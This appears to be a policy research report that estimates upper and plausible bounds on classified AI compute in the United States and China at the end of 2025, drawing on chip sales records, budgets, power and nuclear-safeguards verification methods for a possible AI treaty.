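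The supercomputer survey is a real example of the same bias. Pilz and colleagues compared their dataset with the 25 largest known AI training runs and found a plausible machine for 12 of them. Treating the training runs as the second list would suggest the dataset covered about half of all systems. Three of the 12 machines were in the dataset only because of reports about the training run, so those matches weren't independent. Without them, the figure is 9 of 25, or 36 percent. That is still nearly twice the top of the coverage range they estimated from several sources, including chip production.

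The comparison is rough because one figure counts training runs and the other measures computing power, but a bias in this direction is to be expected. Companies that publicize their models also tend to publicize their machines, and large machines are more likely to appear on any list. Both effects increase the overlap between the lists and make the estimated total too low, so the estimate is closer to a lower bound on the number of sites than an upper bound.

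Adding a third list doesn't help if it has the same blind spot. A better approach is to choose areas at random and examine every large building in them, whether or not anyone has reported a data center there. That could give a fair estimate of the number of unannounced sites with visible cooling equipment. It would be a poor way to find a particular secret site, since a survey of a tenth of the country would miss it nine times out of ten. It would also miss sites that are underground or well disguised. Baker and colleagues expect satellite and infrared images to be most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

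## What a treaty verifier could add

Open-source analysts can't tell who owns millions of Nvidia's chips, but a treaty could give a verifier the right to demand records that name the buyers. No treaty does this yet. Researchers have proposed several verification systems since 2023, and many of their ideas come from the inspectors who track plutonium and uranium.

### What each kind of access would reveal

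Each kind of access would reduce a different uncertainty from the earlier sections:

| What the verifier sees | What it would clarify | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sales records that name customers | Who owns the untraced Nvidia chips, up to 4.4 million H100e at the end of 2025 | Buyers acting for someone else |
| Serial numbers | Which owner resold or lost a smuggled chip | Chips that nobody finds |
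| Factory output | Chips made to order for a government | Secret factories |
| Declared inventories | How many chips in a company's cloud do classified work | False declarations |
| Visits to selected sites | The number and type of chips in a building | Sites that nobody has found |

Factory output is unusually easy to check, because TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). A verifier at TSMC could count every chip when it was made, even if the buyer used a false name.

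Hardware inventories would be harder to get. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, compares 24 tools of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, with possible equivalents for AI. She rates the feasibility of mandatory hardware inventories as low for now, because no international body has the power to require them.

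### A material balance for chips

Nuclear inspectors compare what a country's records say it should have with what they find. The same account for AI chips would be

unexplained chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − retirements − counted stock

Take an invented country that started with no AI chips. It has since made or imported 23 million H100e, exported 2.5 million and scrapped 0.5 million. Its books therefore show 20 million, about as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Inspectors count 19.8 million:

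23.0 − 2.5 − 0.5 − 19.8 = 0.2 million

The unexplained 1 percent of the stock is 200,000 H100e, ten times what a frontier-scale training run needs. A treaty could set limits far below frontier scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. By its figures, 200,000 H100e could reach that limit in less than an hour and a half.

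The missing chips may have an innocent explanation, such as broken servers that somebody threw away without telling the accountants. On the other hand, a balance can come out at zero and still be wrong. If the country reports that it destroyed 50,000 chips but secretly keeps them, the books go down by 50,000 and the inspectors don't expect to see those chips. Unrecorded production has the same effect. The real upper bound is

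hidden chips ≤ unexplained chips + unrecorded production and imports + false exports and retirements + overcounted stock

A verifier therefore has to check the entries as well as the sum. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, suggests instruments on chip-making machines, inspectors at factory gates and witnesses when chips are destroyed. He also suggests storing old chips until they are obsolete before scrapping them, so that falsely reporting their destruction would be less useful.

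### How inspectors treat missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors call the gap between the books and the measured stock "material unaccounted for". The IAEA's goal is to detect a loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, explains why this is so hard at a large plant. The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is

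detectable loss = 3.29 × relative measurement error × throughput

The factor of 3.29 gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of detecting the loss and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Marvin Miller of MIT applied the formula in 1990 to Japan's planned reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, assuming a measurement error of 1 percent, one full inventory a year and about 7,500 kilograms of plutonium passing through between inventories. The smallest loss inspectors could reliably detect was 246 kilograms, enough for more than 30 bombs. At a plant twice as large with the same percentage error, that amount would double.

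The proportions for chips are similar. Eight kilograms is about 0.1 percent of Rokkasho's yearly throughput, and 20,000 H100e is 0.1 percent of a 20-million stock. If the chip account also had an error of 1 percent, the smallest detectable loss would be 658,000 H100e. To detect a loss of 20,000, the error could be no more than about 0.03 percent. That may be achievable, because inspectors can count chips one by one, while plutonium sticks to equipment and ends up in waste that is hard to measure.

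Lyman also describes how slowly inspectors resolve discrepancies. By 1994, a plutonium fuel factory at Tokai in Japan had 69 kilograms unaccounted for. Most of it was probably dust inside the equipment, but the instruments were too imprecise to rule out a diversion of 8 kilograms. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut open the equipment and measure the dust directly. The operator refused until an outside group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment. In November 1996 it said the missing amount was below 10 kilograms.

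Even a government auditing itself can be left with a large gap. The U.S. Department of Energy (2012), in *The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009*, published this account of its plutonium:

| | Metric tons |
|---|---|
| Produced or acquired | 111.7 |
| Removed (waste, weapons tests, exports and so on) | −14.0 |
| Classified transactions and rounding | +0.1 |
| Unaccounted for | −2.4 |
| Stock in September 2009 | 95.4 |

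The missing 2.4 tons would be enough for 300 bombs at 8 kilograms each. The gap was 2.8 tons in 1994, before cleaning out old facilities recovered 0.4 tons. The department thinks much of the remainder went into waste that its early records understated.

Despite these gaps, Baker found no case of a country diverting a bomb's worth of material from a declared facility under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. The more serious failures involved sites that countries hadn't declared. The IAEA has investigated such sites in Syria, North Korea and Iran, which it learned of mainly from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq, where it had special powers after the Gulf War. A chip treaty's verifier could likewise count chips accurately at known data centers but have little chance of finding the others without a tip.

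### Reconstructing past production

Inspectors can sometimes check past plutonium production without relying on the operator's records. In *Nuclear archaeology*, Fetter (1993) proposed measuring long-lived radioactive atoms in the permanent parts of a reactor. These measurements show how many neutrons struck those parts over the reactor's life, and therefore how much plutonium the reactor could have made. *A Graphite Isotope Ratio Method* applies this idea to impurities in reactor graphite and doesn't need detailed operating records.

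A similar method may work for enriched uranium. *Measuring Very Low Radiation Doses in PTFE for Nuclear Forensic Enrichment Reconstruction* (2021) looks for radiation damage in the plastic gaskets of enrichment equipment. It also cites an estimate that the world's past production of weapons-usable material is uncertain by 120 tons in either direction, enough for about 5,000 weapons.

A chip factory has no obvious equivalent of the graphite. A verifier would have to reconstruct the factory's output from records of wafer, chemical and memory purchases, which the factory or its suppliers could falsify.

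Old chips matter much less than old plutonium, though. Only half a ton of the American plutonium decayed in 65 years, so material from the 1940s is still usable. About two-thirds of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 had been sold that year. If the stock kept tripling every year, a verifier who started tracking new chips today would have two-thirds of the total on record after one year and eight-ninths after two, even with no information about older chips.

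An unexplained 200,000 H100e would still be dangerous. A treaty might slow chip production, which would keep old chips important for longer. Training methods also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that they become about three times as efficient each year, so a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024.

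### Serial numbers and sampling

Chips can have serial numbers, unlike plutonium, which comes as powders, liquids and scrap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes registering every high-performance AI chip at the factory and recording each later owner, location and transfer. Inspectors could then choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips.

Baker gives a formula for how many they need to check. If M chips are missing from a list of N, and inspectors want a probability p of choosing at least one of them,

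chips to check = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M ÷ N)

If 1 percent of the chips on a list are missing, checking about 230 at random gives a 90 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. If 0.1 percent are missing, it takes about 2,300 checks. The number of checks depends on the share missing, so it is the same for a list of 2 million chips or 20 million.

Finding one missing chip wouldn't prove much if companies normally lose track of a few. Inspectors would need to know the ordinary loss rate and check enough chips to see whether the actual rate was higher. Sampling from a list can't reveal chips that were never on it.

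Chips are also easy to move. Plutonium sets off radiation detectors, but a switched-off chip gives no signal, and one truck can carry hundreds. Without serial numbers, a country could show inspectors the same chips at two sites. Even with serial numbers, an operator could claim that any missing chip had just left for another data center. Baker suggests requiring sites to keep each chip for a minimum time after it arrives, and having some inspectors watch the exits while others count the chips.

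### Whether to track chips or look for buildings

*An International Agreement* relies heavily on purchase records. Its proposal would collect several years of sales data from chip designers and server makers, and let foreign inspectors check samples. The paper expects that even classified programs bought traceable chips, which is plausible because so few companies can make such chips.

Company records are the weak point, because the government running the secret program may also have power over the companies that keep them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) predicts that a census of existing chips would reach very high coverage fairly easily, but says it couldn't conclusively prove that there are no secret government data centers, partly because governments might get companies to falsify records.

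Spot checks could easily miss a few false entries. If 5 of 10,000 sales records are false and inspectors examine 500, they have a 23 percent chance of picking at least one of the five, and they would then have to notice that it was false. Smuggling, which may have brought China as many as 1.6 million H100e by the end of 2025, adds transactions that honest sellers' records would not show.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* also favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because a state could split its chips among small sites. The review cites an estimate that roughly 500 data centers worldwide have more than 10 megawatts, enough for each to power a cluster of 5,000 H100s. The US Navy also has at least 100 reactors, each able to generate tens of megawatts or more.

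Another reason to track chips from the factory is that most data centers had no AI chips when the review was written, and some ran classified networks that governments wouldn't want to open. Fewer than 20 factories were needed to make AI chips. Tracking works best for chips that haven't been made yet, because those sold before it begins may already be in secret facilities. The review also recommends monitoring data-center construction.

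Earlier work was more confident about monitoring from a distance. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared images as particularly promising because the heat from chips is hard to mask. It also suggests estimating a site's computing from its electricity use. The main advantage is that a country can do both without its rival's permission, so falsified sales records don't matter.

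Wasil and colleagues list ways to escape detection, such as putting a data center inside a power plant. Baker and colleagues later classed satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods, such as interviews, whistleblower programs and national intelligence.

Chip records are the better basis for an upper bound because only they can produce a total. Images are most useful for catching false records. A country that hides the sale of B200s totaling 100,000 H100e still has to supply them with about 100 megawatts, although it could divide them among several sites.

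Suspicions also need to lead to inspections. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) studied 33 arms control treaties and found that countries tend not to demand special inspections when a suspected violator has a powerful ally. It proposes monitoring grid and chip-export data continuously and having anomalies trigger inspections automatically. Automatic triggers could matter a great deal if the suspect is itself a great power, though it could still refuse to admit inspectors.

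### Sites that inspectors can't enter

A government might tell a verifier how many chips do classified work but refuse to say where they are. The United States did something similar when it published its plutonium balance, which gives a combined 67.7 tons for the Defense Department and Pantex, the nuclear weapons plant in Texas, but not the amount in weapons.

*Deferred verification* describes a nuclear treaty under which a country would divide its program into an open part, which inspectors could visit, and a closed part with essentially no inspections. The country would declare a very accurate total for the closed part.

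Suppose that the invented country does this with its 20 million H100e. It declares 500,000 at closed sites, and inspectors count 19.3 million everywhere else:

20.0 − 19.3 = 0.7 million

Up to 700,000 H100e are therefore out of the inspectors' sight. The unexplained 200,000 might also be inside the closed sites, so the upper bound on classified AI compute is 700,000 if the records are accurate and inspectors can confirm that the open chips do no classified work. This bound doesn't depend on the declared 500,000, and a verifier can calculate it without knowing where any classified chips are, as long as the production and trade records include the chips that went to closed sites.

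Inspectors could check the declaration by counting chips at the site's gate. For 13 years, about 30 American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Chip inspectors would need to know how many chips were already at the site and watch everything that came in or out. The government would also have to reveal the site's location.

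Baker is fairly optimistic that countries would declare the locations of their data centers, because the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The comparison is weaker for a classified cloud in an ordinary commercial building, because a missile base is hard to hide from satellites anyway and declaring it reveals less.

Another option is managed access, which lets inspectors into a sensitive site under agreed restrictions, such as a fixed route and covered screens. Counting chips this way reveals less than checking what they do. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that a single cluster may serve companies, intelligence agencies and the military. An inspector who studied its chips and connections could learn how quickly a rival can mobilize computing power and where the rival's bottlenecks are.

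Daley expects this fear to reinforce itself, because a government that worries about spying gives inspectors less information, which makes its rivals more doubtful and leads them to demand more access. The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar dispute in 1963 over a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviets offered three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. The treaty they eventually signed left out underground tests, which needed inspections most.

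Sampling might offer a compromise. A government could give inspectors a list of serial numbers, let them choose a few hundred, and bring those chips to a neutral room without their storage drives. The inspectors would learn whether the sampled chips existed but not where they had been. They would still have to make sure nobody had copied the serial numbers onto other chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* recommends keeping AI data centers out of sensitive military facilities, because they would be much harder to inspect there. The US Army, however, plans to lease land for data centers on nine bases.

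### Exemptions for military chips

Governments might also insist on leaving military chips out of a treaty. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* treats this as an open choice. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent, since it lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

How much an exemption weakens the bound depends on what it covers. In the invented country, the possibilities are:

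| Rule for military chips | Chips on the books | Chips counted | What the verifier can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exemption | 20.0 million | 19.8 million | 200,000 are unexplained |
| No inspections, limit of 500,000 | 20.0 million | 19.3 million | 700,000 are out of sight, 200,000 more than the limit |
| No inspections, no limit | 20.0 million | 19.3 million | 700,000 are out of sight, and the government can say they are all exempt |
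| No inspections, no limit and no sales records | Unknown | 19.3 million | No upper bound |

If the exemption has no limit, the verifier can no longer identify a violation, because the government can say that any missing chips are military. The upper bound of 700,000 still holds, because the chips appear in the production records.

If the exemption also covers those records, the bound disappears. The books could show 19.3 million chips, matching the count, whether the military had 100,000 more or 5 million more. The verifier would again have to estimate from budgets, electricity and cooling equipment, like any outside analyst.

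A treaty could avoid this by recording every chip at the factory and setting a fixed limit on the number exempt from inspection. The American plutonium balance does something similar on a small scale, combining secret transactions with rounding errors in a single published line of 0.1 tons so that the total still adds up. The limit would preserve the upper bound, but it wouldn't control what the military did with the exempt chips. An exemption of 500,000 H100e would allow 25 clusters, each large enough for a frontier-scale training run.

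## Combining the limits: the United States and China

At the end of 2025, the United States probably had between 50,000 and 500,000 H100e doing classified work. The ceiling is about 3.3 million if we assume very generous spending, but sales records alone can't rule out 17 million. China plausibly had between 10,000 and 450,000, with a ceiling of about 4 million.

The calculation is for December 31, 2025, because Epoch AI's breakdown of chip owners ends on that date. An asterisk in the tables marks a number based on judgment rather than on a record.

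### Inputs for the United States

| Input | Hardware it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Chips without a known owner | Government-owned machines | At most 7.6 million H100e |
| Intelligence toplines since October 2022 | Intelligence programs, owned or rented | $337 billion |
| Share of the toplines spent on AI hardware | The same | 1%, 3% or 10%* |
| Pentagon procurement and research money | Other military programs | About $975 billion |
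| Share of that spent on classified AI hardware | The same | 0.1%, 0.3% or 1%* |
| Price of owned hardware | Both | $18,000 per H100e for servers, $31,000 with a new building |
| Price of rented hardware | Company-owned machines | $9,400 per H100e a year |
| Power at known sites | Venado and El Capitan | About 40 megawatts |
| Power at possible sites | Five Air Force bases | At least 500 megawatts |

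The first row starts from the 4.4 million Nvidia H100e that could lack a known owner and adds an allowance for AMD's chips. The quarters in Epoch AI's January 2026 table sum to 1.0 million H100e of AMD chips through September 2025, and another quarter like the last one would bring that to 1.2 million. Most of them belong to Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, but the row counts all of them because it is a ceiling. The designers that Epoch AI doesn't track add up to 2 million more.

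The intelligence budget totals include about $100 billion for fiscal 2023, when H100s first sold in quantity, and a quarter of the fiscal 2026 request. The Pentagon figure is a round $300 billion a year. Both totals include some of the same intelligence money, so the ceiling is slightly higher than it needs to be.

A separate bill funds the nuclear weapons laboratories, so neither budget row covers them. Their largest machines are publicly known, and the calculation adds the ones already described. Venado has 2,560 H100e. El Capitan belongs to the same weapons program, and counting all of its chips as classified adds about 44,000. This assumes the laboratories have no unannounced large AI machines.

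### Government-owned machines

Three kinds of limit could apply to machines that the government owns.

Sales records imply an upper limit of 7.6 million H100e on classified AI compute. That limit covers any new machine from an ordinary supplier, but not chips bought second-hand or made to order.

Money gives a lower number. If AI took 10 percent of the toplines and 1 percent of the Pentagon money, and all of it went to servers in buildings the agencies already had,

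(10% × $337 billion + 1% × $975 billion) ÷ $18,000 ≈ 2.4 million

and the nuclear laboratories' known machines bring it to about 2.5 million.

Power doesn't give a national limit. The chips in Venado and El Capitan need about 40 megawatts, and the five Air Force bases could hold roughly 500,000 H100e in B200s if each base got 100 megawatts. But at the end of 2025 the land at those bases was only on offer, and a limit for these seven sites doesn't cover any others. Cooling equipment has the same problem.

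The lowest valid limit for government-owned machines is therefore 2.5 million, and it depends on the spending shares. Without those shares, the limit rises to 7.6 million.

Power still helps check whether 2.5 million H100e is plausible. At a PUE of 1.2, that much compute in B200s would need about 2.5 gigawatts. This would take 250 sites just under 10 megawatts, the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable, or 25 sites of 100 megawatts. Hiding that much hardware would be a huge undertaking, so the true number is probably far lower.

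### Adding company-owned machines

Renting hardware draws on the same budgets as buying it. Ten percent of the 2025 toplines could pay for either, so adding a full purchase limit to a full rental limit counts that money twice.

Buying servers with all the money through 2024 and renting with the money from 2025 gives the most hardware. A year's rent costs about half as much as a server, so renting provides about twice as much hardware in the last year.

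| | Low shares* | Middle shares* | High shares* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share of intelligence toplines | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| AI share of Pentagon procurement and research | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Servers bought through 2024, H100e | 166,000 | 499,000 | 1.66 million |
| Hardware rented in 2025, H100e | 144,000 | 431,000 | 1.44 million |
| Total | 310,000 | 930,000 | 3.1 million |

Amazon's $1 billion of credits for intelligence agencies could add at most 106,000 H100e, and the nuclear laboratories' machines add 47,000. This brings the ceiling with high shares to about 3.3 million H100e. Adding the two full limits would have given about 4 million.

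Sales records put almost no limit on how much classified work could run on company-owned machines. The five hyperscalers and CoreWeave owned about 15 million H100e. Some of those chips have known users. OpenAI had at least 1.25 million at the low end of its interval, Anthropic probably had a million or more, and Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind between 1 and 2.5 million. Subtracting the low figures still leaves about 12 million that, as far as the records show, could be used for anything.

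The same subtraction for the whole world starts with 22 million H100e, including the untracked designers. Subtracting the compute of Chinese companies, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind leaves about 17 million. This ceiling doesn't depend on assumptions about how agencies spend their money, but it is too high to be useful. It also includes chips in other countries, since according to Epoch AI's analysis of customs records, only 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States.

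### The American range

| H100e at the end of 2025 | Disclosed floor | Plausible range* | Ceiling at high spending shares* | Hard ceiling from sales records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-owned | 2,560 | 50,000–400,000 | 2.5 million | 7.6 million |
| Company-owned | No published count | 0–100,000 | 1.5 million | 12 million |
| Total | 2,560 | 50,000–500,000 | 3.3 million | 17 million |

Neither ceiling column adds up exactly. In the spending column, the two rows include some of the same money. In the last column, the 7.6 million figure is based on a lower assumed number of hyperscaler-owned chips than the 12 million figure.

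The floor counts only Venado, which NNSA announced was moving to a classified network. The low end of the plausible range adds El Capitan. The high end assumes the middle spending shares and the full cost of $31,000 per H100e, which gives about 420,000 H100e, rounded up to leave room for the nuclear laboratories and cheap rentals.

The figure for company-owned machines is the least certain. If all the money from the Pentagon's classified cloud orders and an average year of the intelligence agencies' C2E contract had gone to AI chips in one year, it would have rented about 500,000 H100e. That assumes C2E is worth $50 billion, which is a guess. The top of the range is 100,000 H100e because a fifth of the money seems like a lot for AI when these clouds mostly sold ordinary computing and storage.

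Two later statements make a number above 500,000 hard to believe. In August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia presented 100,000 GPUs, or about 250,000 H100e, as a major expansion for the government. The Pentagon described its existing GPU clusters as fragmented in its request. Neither statement is proof, because the companies were promoting their products and the Pentagon was arguing for its request.

### Changing one assumption at a time

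The ceiling of 3.3 million is only as good as its inputs. The table changes each one and leaves the others alone:

| Change | New ceiling, million H100e |
|---|---|
| AI gets 5% of the intelligence toplines instead of 10% | 2.1 |
| AI gets 20% | 5.7 |
| AI gets 60%, about the most that staff costs would allow | 14.7 |
| AI gets 2% of Pentagon procurement and research instead of 1% | 3.9 |
| Agencies have to build new data centers, at $31,000 per H100e | 2.6 |
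| Agencies get custom chips at $5,900 per H100e | 6.7 |
| Classified rent costs half as much again | 2.7 |
| A million more Nvidia H100e have no known owner | 3.3 |

The ceiling depends most on the share of the toplines that goes to AI. Each extra percentage point adds about 240,000 H100e, equivalent to more than twelve frontier-scale training clusters. At 60 percent, the money would buy more servers than the sales records allow, so the 7.6 million limit from those records applies to government-owned machines instead. Sales records affect the result only in that row.

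The last row shows the reverse. Epoch AI's count of untraced chips was once off by about a million H100e. An error of that size wouldn't change this ceiling, but it would raise the hard ceiling on government-owned machines from 7.6 million to 8.6 million H100e.

The custom-chip row assumes that a government has its own chip designed and pays about as much for it as Amazon pays for Trainium2. Epoch AI's price comparison finds that Trainium2 gave more than four times as much computing per dollar as an H100 in late 2025, because Amazon pays little more than the chip costs to make. Amazon's price is about $4,000 per chip, or $5,900 per H100e. At a similar price, the government's money would buy three times as much computing, and the chips wouldn't be in the sales records. The row ignores the cost of servers, so it overstates what the government would get.

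Component records make the full-size version of this scenario unlikely. Five million H100e with 80 gigabytes of memory each would need 400 million gigabytes of HBM, worth $4 to $8 billion, or 13 to 27 percent of what the four big American chip designers spent on HBM in 2025. An order that large should have left a visible gap in the memory data, even if it were spread over two years.

### Why the limits aren't independent

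If the estimates from defense budgets, site power and chip shipments were similar, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share inputs.

The most important shared input is the amount of computing per megawatt. The full cost of $31,000 per H100e is Amazon's $38.5 million per megawatt divided by 1,237 H100e per megawatt, and the power limit multiplies a site's megawatts by the same 1,237. Chips twice as efficient would double both the computing that a billion dollars buys and the computing that a 100-megawatt site holds. If an analyst assumes the wrong chip, both limits will be wrong in the same direction and will still agree with each other.

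The estimate of chips sold and the budget limit also both depend on chip prices. Epoch AI divides Nvidia's revenue by a price to estimate how many chips were sold, and dividing an agency's budget by a price gives the number it could buy. If real prices were 10 percent lower than assumed, both numbers would be about 11 percent higher.

The rental price depends on power figures because it is OpenAI's cloud bill divided by 1.74 million H100e, a count derived from OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts.

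Shared errors make it more likely that all the bounds are right at once. Three independent bounds that are each 90 percent reliable have only a 73 percent chance of all being right, but if they fail in exactly the same cases, the chance is 90 percent. However, a second or third bound then no longer checks the first. The AI share is not a shared source of error, because the power and sales data don't depend on it, but those data don't help to measure it either.

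### Plans and requests in late 2026

Much of the American hardware that appears in the news didn't exist at the end of 2025, and most of it still didn't in December 2026:

| Status in December 2026 | Item | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Installed | Venado and El Capitan | 47,000 |
| Announced | Amazon and Nvidia's 100,000 government GPUs | About 250,000 |
| Announced | Amazon's 1.3 gigawatts, if full of B300s, partly for unclassified work | Almost 1.5 million |
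| Announced | CoreWeave and Leidos's cloud | No count |
| Requested | $33.7 billion of procurement money for AI infrastructure | About 1.1 million |

The 250,000 may be part of the 1.5 million, so the two shouldn't be added. Even so, adding installed, announced and requested hardware together would give about 2.6 million H100e, more than 50 times the installed amount. The figure for requested hardware uses the corrected cost of $31,000.

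Moving the spending calculation forward a year raises the ceiling from 3.3 million to about 4.1 million, because the government could have bought servers with its 2025 money and rented more with its 2026 money. This calculation uses the old prices. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of a GPU rose by about 30 percent in 2026, so the old rental price overstates how much the government could rent, but newer chips may have made servers cheaper per H100e, which would raise the ceiling. The sales limit grew faster than the spending limit. The central estimate of untraced Nvidia chips had reached 7 to 8 million by the end of September, roughly double the 2025 figure, and secret purchases probably account for little of the increase.

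### The same calculation for China

For China, an analyst can skip the question of who owns each chip. The state has enough power over Chinese companies that any chip in the country could do classified work if the government wanted it to. The ceiling is therefore the whole supply:

| Source, end of 2025 | Central estimate, H100e | High estimate, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 570,000 |
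| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 2.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 1.1 million |
| Total in China | 2.0 million | 4.0 million |

The legal and Chinese-made rows are from ChinaTalk. The smuggling row uses Epoch AI's central estimate and, to be cautious, the top of its resale estimate.

Customs data support the central total. Epoch AI finds that about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in China, including chips made there. Ten percent of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025 is 2 million, though the 10 percent figure probably also covers part of 2026.

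Smuggling accounts for most of the difference between 2 million and the ceiling of 4 million. Using the top of Epoch AI's combined interval, 1.6 million, lowers the ceiling to 3.3 million, and using the top of ChinaTalk's interval lowers it to about 3.0 million. Including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad would raise the 4 million ceiling by as much as 1.8 million, to 5.8 million. The ceiling excludes them because it would be a strange risk for an army to do secret work in a data center that an American company could inspect or switch off. Some of these clusters belong to Chinese companies, though, so excluding them is a judgment.

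Spending figures can't lower the ceiling for China. Its military spending may have reached $470 billion in 2025, and one percent of three years at that level is $14.1 billion. That would buy about 780,000 H100e at the price of smuggled Supermicro servers, but only about 180,000 in domestic data centers at the $79,000 each implied by Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site ($6.4 billion for 81,000 H100e). The choice of price therefore changes the answer by a factor of more than four, and the one percent share is also open to dispute. The defense budget also excludes the civilian intelligence ministry.

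Lists of sites are no better. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared countries' AI clusters using Epoch AI's data and warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds, because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque.

| H100e in China at the end of 2025 | Disclosed floor | Plausible range* | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified AI compute | No confirmed count | 10,000–450,000 | 4.0 million |

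The bottom of the plausible range is slightly above the 7,500 H100e that the military's published contracts might have paid for. The top starts from ChinaTalk's estimate that surveillance, military-related and industrial AI together need 45,000 H100e running constantly. If only a tenth of the chips are working at any moment, that takes

45,000 ÷ 0.10 = 450,000

Much of that work isn't classified, so the upper limit is generous. But that limit depends on the number ChinaTalk's writer was least confident in.

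The two countries' ranges have similar upper limits for very different reasons. The US limit of 500,000 H100e would be about 3 percent of the AI computing power in the United States, while the Chinese limit of 450,000 would be more than a fifth of China's. The evidence on China is too thin to justify a lower limit, so the higher percentage doesn't mean that China's government uses a larger share of the country's chips.

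Records of buyers do not help narrow the limit on China's classified compute, because ordinary-looking institutions can do secret work. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutions have been acquiring restricted Nvidia chips directly. Some universities belong to the military, and others may work for it under contract.

The Chinese ceiling for December 2026 depends mostly on Huawei. Under what it called very aggressive assumptions, the Council on Foreign Relations projected that Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, adding 1.5 million H100e at 0.77 H100e per chip. It assumed 800,000 chips for 2025 and described that as double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now uses 800,000 as its central figure for that year, so a ceiling for 2026 should probably allow for the three million chips, or 2.3 million H100e, that US officials have considered possible. That would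 put the total above 6 million H100e before any new smuggling.

Legal imports may have added very little. Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that Nvidia hadn't shipped any H200 chips to China, despite having American licenses and Chinese orders. The United States required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing had told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their overseas operations.

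### What size of program the records could exclude

The table compares both countries' ceilings with five sizes, using B200s at a PUE of 1.2 for power and $18,000 per H100e for servers:

| Size, H100e | Power | Cost of servers | Excluded in the United States? | Excluded in China? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | $180 million | No | No |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | $1.8 billion | No | No |
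| 1 million | 1 gigawatt | $18 billion | No, but unlikely | No, but unlikely |
| 4 million | 4 gigawatts | $72 billion | Only if the spending shares hold | Barely |
| 27 million | 27 gigawatts | $486 billion | Yes | Yes |

No public record comes close to ruling out a program of 10,000 H100e in either country. The servers would cost less than the NSA pays in an average year under its computing contract with HPE, and the site would be at the edge of what satellites can detect.

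A stock of **100,000 H100e** would match the world's largest AI data center in September 2024, xAI's Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI. By late 2025 that size was no longer unusual. The servers would have cost about half a percent of combined US intelligence budgets since 2022. An analyst would probably notice a single 100-megawatt site, but could easily mistake it for a commercial one. In China, this stock would be about 5 percent of the chips in the country, well within the uncertainty about how many were smuggled in. The plausible ranges for both countries include this amount, which is five times what a frontier-scale training run needs.

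The servers for an American program of one million H100e would have cost about 5 percent of three years of intelligence spending, and the program would have needed a gigawatt of power. A program of this size is double the top of the plausible range, and it would have required secrecy about construction on the scale of the largest commercial sites. The spending ceiling still allows three such programs. A Chinese program of the same size would have needed half of all the chips in the country at a time when Chinese companies were short of them. The companies that lost the chips should have noticed, but they have little reason to tell foreigners.

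Epoch AI's best guess is that three American labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had less than 4 million H100e available between them at the end of 2025. Its estimates for each lab are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1 million or more for Anthropic, and 600,000 to 700,000 for xAI, which add up to roughly 3.4 million.

That is close to the American ceiling of 3.3 million. The records therefore only narrowly exclude a secret program as large as the three labs combined, and only if AI got no more than 10 percent of intelligence money. At 11 percent, the ceiling would be 3.5 million and the records would no longer exclude such a program. A program of 4 million is somewhat easier to exclude, since it would take about 13 percent. Nobody has suggested that a program this large exists, and it is very hard to imagine one, but the reasons for ruling it out are common sense about budgets and construction,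 with little help from chip records.

In China, 4 million H100e of classified compute would take every chip in the country, even under the highest estimates for all three sources, leaving none for Alibaba, ByteDance or anyone else. The Chinese data cannot come closer than this to ruling out a figure.

**A national project.** The largest estimate comes from Berg and Ho (2025), *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, a thought experiment for Epoch AI about the largest AI project the United States could carry out by the end of 2027. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4 percent of GDP at its peak, or about $122 billion a year today, and the Apollo program cost twice that. Berg and Ho extended the trend in Nvidia's American sales and got around $230 billion a year for hardware, close to the Apollo figure, and 27 million H100e. Those chips could do about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. After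 allowing for power, their headline figure is 2 × 10²⁹.

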